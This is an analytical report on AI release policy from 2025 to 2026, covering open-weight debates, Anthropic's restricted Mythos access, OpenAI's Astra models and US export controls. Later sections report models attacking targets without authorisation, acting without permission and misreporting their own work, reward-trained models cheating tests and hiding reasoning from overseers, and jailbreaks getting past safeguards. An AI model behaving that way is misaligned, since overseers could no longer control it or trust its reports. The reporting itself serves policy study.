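The second draft came out five days before President Trump took office. On his first day he revoked the Biden order that had led to both documents. On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 recommendations and a section in favour of open models.

The Action Plan gives some of the same reasons as NTIA. Start-ups can build on open models without depending on one provider, organisations can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need access to the weights for their research. It adds the geopolitical reason that American open models could become standards around the world. It leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. The government's role is to create favourable conditions, for instance by helping academics and start-ups get computing power more easily and helping small businesses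 adopt open models.

The federal government therefore still did not restrict open weights, in line with NTIA's main conclusion. Part of the monitoring also continued. The AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that wrote AI 800-1, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models for dangerous abilities in computer security, chemistry and biology. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. The Action Plan did not take up NTIA's proposal for thresholds at which officials would consider restrictions, so the government may find that a model is dangerous and have no agreed response.

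The change of administration did not affect the Partnership's guidance, which had never depended on the government.

| | Partnership on AI | NTIA | NIST draft | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for holding weights back | The model is at the frontier | Marginal risk substantially outweighs marginal benefit | Remaining misuse risk is more than the developer can manage | None |
| Evidence required | Enough testing and experience to give confidence in risk management | Indicators for each risk, measured against thresholds | Tests of abilities and safeguards, compared with existing tools | None before release |
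| Who decides | Developer | Developer, unless the government restricts a class of models | Developer | Developer |
| Monitoring after release | Developer, hosting sites and companies that adapt the model | Government | Developer, with help from hosting sites and others | Government tests of some models |

The Partnership and NTIA differ most on the burden of proof. The Partnership wants the developer of a frontier model to be confident in its safety before publishing the weights, while NTIA wants the government to have strong evidence of danger before it forbids publication. These positions are compatible, because people often have good reason not to do something that the law should still allow. Partnership on AI itself made this distinction in its *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), where it argued that any measures imposed specifically on open models should address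 a marginal risk.

### The argument over marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues set out the most systematic version of this argument in early 2024. In their framework, an analyst first describes a specific threat, then asks how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst next examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

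In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. An open model can write such an email, but so can a person, and spam filters examine more than the quality of the prose. To establish a marginal risk, a researcher would have to show that open models let criminals deceive more people despite those filters, not just that a model can write a good email.

Critics reply that the method favours publication when evidence is scarce, as it always is for a new model. Testing closed models first, as NTIA proposed, helps only if officials can access those models and have enough time to act on what they find.

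An open model's marginal risk can also change while the model itself stays the same. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally good at breaking into computers, and anyone can trick the closed one into helping. The open weights then add little risk. If the closed model's developer later starts checking customers' identities and blocking attacks, the same weights add much more risk, because they have become the easiest way around those controls. An assessment made on the day of release can therefore be out of date a few months later.

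Opponents of open release argue mostly that it can't be undone. In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks six months of hosted use would reveal whether its model has a dangerous ability. Publishing the weights immediately would bring $10 million in extra benefits over those months, but would cause $1 billion in damage if the ability exists. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the expected damage is $50 million, so the developer should wait. At 0.5 percent, it is $5 million, so the developer should publish. The two choices are equal at 1 percent, and nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

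The example also assumes that no one else publishes a similar model. If a competitor will do so in a month, waiting six months delays the damage by only one month. Supporters of openness add that serious harm often requires equipment or materials as well as a model. NIST makes the same point, and the protein designers made a similar one. Controls on physical supplies protect less against computer attacks, because an attacker may need little more than a computer and a network connection.

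Open models can also help defenders. Thorbecke points out in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, in its response. The attacker was an unreleased model from OpenAI, which keeps its best weights private. The incident is good evidence that closed models can be dangerous and open ones useful, but a single case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall.

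### A shorter runway

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. NTIA took nine months to produce its report after Biden's order, and NIST took six months to revise its first draft. With a lag that short, if a dangerous ability had appeared in a closed model when either agency started writing, open models would probably have matched it before the agency finished.

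In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It came third on a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, according to News Anyway's *China’s Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026).

| Model | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 Max | 1,815 | Closed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 1,747.8 | Closed |
| Kimi K3 | 1,687 | Open from 27 July |
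| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600 | Closed |

An open-weight model had thus overtaken one of Anthropic's recent models and come close to the leaders. But the test measures ordinary professional work, which a model can do well without being good at designing weapons. The gap in dangerous abilities could be larger or smaller than the gap on this test, which is why NTIA wanted separate indicators for each risk.

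A short gap weakens the case for stopping an American company from publishing a model no better than K3, because that model would add little to what anyone can already download. But the first developer to publish a model at a new level has a larger effect than before, because it releases nearly the best available abilities and can't withdraw them.

### Kimi K3 and the argument in Washington

Moonshot first offered K3 through its own service. Demand was so high that it stopped taking new subscribers after three days, according to *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, less than two weeks after the announcement. NIST's draft also suggests offering hosted access before releasing weights, but Moonshot's schedule left little time to learn from the hosted stage. Krywko says Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish the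 weights, because other companies could then run K3 on their own machines and Moonshot could compete with American rivals despite its limited computing power.

Few individuals could run the model themselves, because even at half a byte per parameter the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. A hosting company can run it, as could a government or a well-funded criminal group, and Moonshot cannot check what any of them does with it.

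The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Moonshot denied the accusation, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that several AI researchers doubted it was technically plausible. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also claimed that Moonshot had broken American export controls by using Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not rule out sanctions or adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

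These accusations concerned intellectual property and chips. They could justify penalties against Moonshot even if K3 were harmless, and they do not address the questions in NTIA's template, such as who has gained the ability to build a weapon.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, raised safety concerns, writing that he was surprised the Chinese state still allowed companies to publish such good models "given potential risks". He also suggested that the administration's best move was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. For example, the Federal Reserve could warn that they might contain backdoors, and banks would stop using them without a formal ban. He later said he was predicting this, not recommending it, and that he supported open models until AI became too dangerous.

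David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable". He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. A vague official warning would also be poor guidance by NTIA's standards, because it needs no published evidence and sets no threshold a developer could meet.

Much of the industry opposed a ban. A group of 179 start-ups and founders wrote to the administration, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a separate letter defending open models. Anthropic signed neither letter. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google had commercial reasons as well as principled ones, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and the other two rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because it earns most of its money from closed models.

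The two letters and the Action Plan all say that the United States needs strong open models of its own. The Action Plan treats foreign models mainly as competition, while the start-ups want to keep using them. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, links Washington's concern to the growing use of Chinese models abroad, which an American ban would not stop.

A ban could still serve some purposes, such as keeping a model with a hidden backdoor out of American banks. Concern about security has some basis, since NIST reports that CAISI found Chinese models more vulnerable than American ones to attacks that hijack AI agents. But a ban would do little against deliberate misuse. Thorbecke argues that everyone outside the United States could still download the weights, and a criminal inside the country could get them from abroad. NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions on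 weights depend on agreement between countries, and K3's developer was in Beijing.

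## Limited release of frontier models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, less than four months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Ordinary customers could not use the model even through a hosted service, and Anthropic did not plan a general release. Whereas OpenAI had published small versions of GPT-2 first and the full model last, Anthropic let a few organisations use the full model from the start and gave everyone else a long description of it.

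### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted defenders to start work before then.

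Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the model's ability to attack software flaws came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and that Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. They gave two models a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have one by morning. Shevlane and Dafoe had worried most about people who can use a discovery but not make it, and a model like this greatly enlarges that group.

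Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a clear improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance. In the same tests, however, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

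### Who got access

Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

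On 2 June, the day President Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models before release, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic, and for most could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

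That criterion is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how consistently Anthropic applied it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new participants. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times identified NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among them. The early choices could look odd, since in April the model was reportedly available to the National Security Agency but not to CISA, the American agency responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure.

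NIST's unfinished draft on misuse had suggested this kind of start in January 2025, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention it.

### A report without the model

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it did not sell. The earlier model card for GPT-2 was a short warning to its users.

Carlini and colleagues left out the details of more than 99 percent of the flaws they found, because nobody had repaired them yet. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, short codes that anyone can compute from a document and that change if the document changes. Anthropic will publish the document behind each hash once the flaw is repaired, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Readers can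 then confirm that Anthropic already had that exact document in April.

A hash can prove when someone wrote a document, but not whether the flaw it describes is serious or how many of the thousands of others are real. To check both, Carlini and colleagues relied on outside contractors, who reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them.

### OpenAI restricts the use instead of the model

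OpenAI made a different choice that spring with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI considered it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and it seemed only slightly weaker than Mythos Preview overall.

OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5 to the public. The model was meant to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, but people vetted under OpenAI's "Trusted Access" program could make some of these requests. OpenAI also gave vetted defenders a less restricted version for finding flaws and studying malware.

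The public release of GPT-5.5 let people use it immediately for ordinary tasks, such as writing essays or analysing spreadsheets, without waiting for banks to repair their software. But public safety then depended on the model refusing harmful requests. AISI bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards during testing, and although OpenAI says it fixed the problem, the institute could not verify the final version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision. It also criticised Anthropic, whose security it thought inadequate after a leak involving Mythos that same week.

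### One model, several kinds of access

Anthropic soon adopted a similar approach. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models, and gave the organisations in Glasswing a less restricted version, Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about computer security and biology and passed them to an older model. An Anthropic manager said the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would be diverted too. Anthropic seems to have made the general release possible by using broad safeguards in place of precise ones.

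In August, Anthropic added a narrower kind of access, after the US government had temporarily suspended both models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a particular result, such as a suggested repair. The customer can't give the model other instructions. Thousands of companies could benefit from these products without Anthropic having to decide whether to trust each of their employees with the model.

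On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single list of vetted users with three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules, which were still in force in early December.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
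| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants have to prove who they are. Individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. A small testing firm without well-known accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest tier.

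In 2019 each stage of GPT-2's release was a larger model, which made sense because the smaller versions wrote worse text on every subject. Now one model can serve several stages. By late November Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted version scored 75.3 percent on a test of scientific work and the safeguarded public version scored 74.6 percent. If that result is typical, most scientists lose very little by using the public version, but a researcher whose work resembles an attack or the design of a dangerous protein could lose much more.

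### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI shelved

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for deciding what precautions a model needs. A model at this level could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, Fortune (2026) was describing Astra as the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release.

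The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the order:

1. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program received the model first.
2. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days.
3. The strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers.

The first two steps were only a few days apart, which is too short to learn much about a model's effects and much shorter than the months between the GPT-2 releases. The limited release protected the public mainly through its last restriction, which limited what people could do with Astra and had no announced end.

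In its safety overview, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its protections against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions by itself. Vetting users helps only with misuse, because the model can take harmful actions even when the user is honest. In AISI's simulations, Astra was more likely than OpenAI's two previous models to attack targets without authorisation.

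This second danger stopped the next release. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes continued working without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

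Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI wanted a persistent model, but persistence also makes a model more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. OpenAI attributed the pause to the model's behavior in the company's own tests, not to the threat from criminals, so choosing customers more carefully would not have solved the problem.

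### What defenders did with the time

The strongest argument for Glasswing is that partners found and repaired flaws before attackers had a similar model. In its first progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 flaws that it and its partners considered serious. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

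Mozilla and Cloudflare can fix their own products, but open-source software is harder to fix because much of it depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and few of the flaws it found have been fixed. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's report and its public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted at the time. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides the later figures.

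| | 22 May | Nearly five months into the project |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Experts must reproduce each flaw and check its severity before Anthropic reports it. A maintainer then writes the fix, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had reported roughly 500 flaws a month since April, and at that rate, reporting the remaining 23,600 or so would take almost four years. Many are minor or will turn out to be false positives, and Anthropic may speed up, but no plausible delay would be long enough to fix everything.

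In April, Logan Graham, who works on model testing at Anthropic, told Axios that other companies would release comparable models in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, although the company limited its full cyber abilities to vetted users. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

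The delay was probably still worthwhile for the most widely used software, which Anthropic's partners examined first. A repaired browser protects everyone who updates it. But nobody has measured how many attacks the repairs prevented, and not all of the repairs required secrecy. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

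The computer security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and he objected to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding the details.

Anthropic had a good reason for withholding most of its findings until the flaws were fixed, but as it published more, some of its claims looked weaker. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as serious, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. The ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn and 202 as fixed. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

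VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Garrity was using Anthropic's own data. The maintainers' ratings deserve more weight than the contractors' 89 percent agreement in April, because maintainers know how people use their software. Anthropic's early counts of "high-severity" flaws were therefore probably too high, and the public needed months to find this out. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was weak, and Garrity himself calls such tools incredibly valuable.

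With access to the model, independent researchers could have tested the claim in days. AISI did have access, which is an improvement on 2019, when readers depended on OpenAI and the four partners it had chosen. But AISI is a government institute that tests models' abilities, and it does not audit a company's list of discoveries.

### Favoured companies and dependent scientists

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, received Mythos Preview when most of their smaller rivals could not get it. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now decide which defenders can use the best tools, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It is too early to say how large an advantage this gave them. Three months of exclusive use might matter much more to a start-up with one product than to a company with a hundred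 established ones.

The developers also gain, since they can describe a model as too dangerous for the public and sell it to selected customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's announcement "incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. Altman was talking about a competitor, and OpenAI had faced the same accusation over GPT-2. The $100 million in free use makes a quick profit an unlikely motive, though companies often use such offers to win customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that by August both companies were preparing to go public, so investors were following every release decision.

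The October tiers reduced the unfairness. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply for Defense Access and may get an answer in two days. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. But applicants need a paid account, must let Anthropic keep records of their use, and may lose access if Anthropic decides they have broken its rules.

Scientists outside computer security have a similar problem. Biologists who need the less restricted version of Mythos 5.2 must apply through a separate program for the life sciences. A two-year project planned around it depends on Anthropic's rules, prices and choice of models. The company offered four versions of Mythos in less than eight months, and a study that used the first may be hard to repeat even for someone with access to the fourth. A laboratory that downloads a model's weights can keep the same version indefinitely, which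 is one reason many researchers still prefer somewhat weaker open-weight models.

### Models that may never leave the company

GPT-2's restriction lasted nine months, whereas Anthropic tied the wider release of Mythos to better safeguards rather than a date. Some employees now doubt that certain models can ever be released. On 24 November Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries: that rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them.

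Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* also mentions two options in between, keeping future models for internal use or giving them only to a limited group of companies and researchers. It is hard to know how common these views are because the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models. But OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier make the concerns more credible.

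Companies can publish results from models they haven't released. According to Axios, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that was written with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. OpenAI has used an unreleased model to help produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without the model that helped write it, so publishing results alone works better in mathematics than in computer security. But they still can't find out how often the model failed or use it on their own problems.

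Neither company rejected the employees' concerns. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so had drawbacks. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. Anthropic also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, supports that warning.

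Despite the report, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 that same week. In Washington, the report prompted calls for Congress to act. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year.

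## The US government's part in release decisions in 2026

In spring 2026 about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. Around the start of May the White House said it opposed the plan. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Anthropic did not say at the time whether it would challenge the government's authority to limit the model's distribution. About a month later, on 2 June, it admitted about 150 organisations to the project.

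Until May 2026, the administration had put speed first and shown little interest in checking models before release. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change of approach. Over the following months, officials influenced releases in several ways, only one of which had the force of law.

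| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1 May | White House opposes wider access to Mythos Preview | Request |
| 5 May | Commerce Department announces tests with three developers | Agreements |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on reviewing frontier models | Executive order, voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off | Export-control law |
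| Around 25 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers | Request |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic's models | Export-control law |
| 1 August | Officials finish the testing framework | The June order |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with Trump | Voluntary commitment |
| 3 December | The signatories set dates for carrying it out | Voluntary commitment |

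### The text of the June order

Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, and he later signed a narrower version.

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defending government computers. Its third section, on new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. A model above a certain threshold would become a "covered frontier model".

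The director of the NSA determines that threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Under a separate clause, developers work out with "the Federal Government" whether a particular model reaches it. The order doesn't assign that decision to a single official, but the NSA will probably dominate it because its director sets the threshold.

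The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners who will get early access.

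The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer gives its model to partners, not from its public release. A developer that wants security companies to have its model on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and the public release could follow at any time after that. A developer that plans to publish its weights immediately, with no partner stage, has no obvious date to count back from. The order also has no instructions for what should happen if officials find something alarming during the 30 days.

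Like NIST's draft AI 800-1, the order provides for staged release, but it also has the government help choose the early users. That could correct a weakness of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic chose the early users. The order says operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help accessing such tools, and few of them could lobby an AI company for early access.

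Trump also ordered a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. This national form of coordinated disclosure might help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Anthropic's scans, though volunteers would still have to write many of the repairs.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. The order would not apply to a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was not unusually good at attacking computers.

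The third section ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This offers limited reassurance, because the clause covers only that section and a later one preserves whatever powers other laws already give federal departments. Another provision prevents anyone from using the order as grounds to sue the government. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law ten days later without contradicting the order, and the developer could not rely on the clause in court.

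In the same month, the White House curbed the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, according to Gizmodo, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI had been sharing its findings about models' capabilities with the public. Classified tests set by the NSA may be better for finding dangerous cyber abilities, but outside researchers will learn much less from them.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

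The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Press reports mentioned fears that China or Russia could turn the models into weapons. An unnamed senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. By that account, the government objected to the company's conduct as well as the flaw.

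Anthropic complied but disagreed. In a demonstration it had watched, the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it, which defenders do every day. Other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. In effect, Anthropic was arguing that the marginal risk was close to zero.

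Anthropic added that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It relied on making jailbreaks limited or expensive and on monitoring use, and it kept customers' data for 30 days for that monitoring. It wrote that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would, if applied across the industry, stop nearly all new releases.

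Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because they have seen neither the demonstration nor the government's evidence. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and a skilled attacker might find serious flaws with a technique that found minor ones in one demonstration. But the burden of explaining the decision was on the government, because it had shut off a product that, according to Anthropic, reached hundreds of millions of people, and had offered the company only verbal evidence.

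The directive was also badly matched to the reported danger. It targeted foreign users, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, the American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. The government may have used export law because it was probably the fastest tool available.

The effects spread beyond Anthropic. Hashim (2026) mentions in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Legion, a legal-technology start-up, sued the government and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". NSA analysts testing Mythos reportedly lost access to it during the conflict.

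In the last week of June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, DW reports. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

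These are promises about future conduct. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what technical or policy changes Anthropic had made, particularly to keep foreign nationals out. So nobody outside the talks can tell whether the model was safer when it returned than when Anthropic switched it off.

### How using a model can count as an export

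According to a law-firm guide in the National Law Review (2026), the directive is the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. These controls cover technology and software as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main body of rules, and it can send a single company a letter requiring it to obtain a licence.

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, US export rules treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The reasoning is that people take what they know home. A chip maker may therefore need a licence before an engineer on a temporary visa can see certain designs, although permanent residents generally don't count as foreign nationals.

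This reasoning applies much less clearly to a hosted model. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. For years, the bureau had generally advised that using software on a provider's computers is not an export of that software. The June directive, however, restricted such use. The directive's interpretation could have faced a serious court challenge, but the government withdrew the controls after 18 days.

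It also created practical problems for other companies. As the National Law Review points out, a firm could break the rules without any foreign employee logging in to Claude, because its sales software or coding tools might pass requests to the model automatically.

Scientists seldom deal with export controls because of two long-standing exemptions. The first covers published information, meaning unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain (for instance, from a library, conference or public website) and pass on. The second covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers can lose the second exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons.

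These exemptions can lead the law to treat more cautious developers more strictly. The controls usually do not apply to a developer who posts model weights for everyone, but they can still apply to one who gives the same weights only to vetted researchers under a secrecy agreement, because that is not publication in the legal sense. Lawmakers designed the exemptions to protect open science, and they work well for ordinary papers but less well for structured access, which falls between publication and secrecy.

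The Commerce Department issued a general rule on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because the department thought controlling them would achieve little. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

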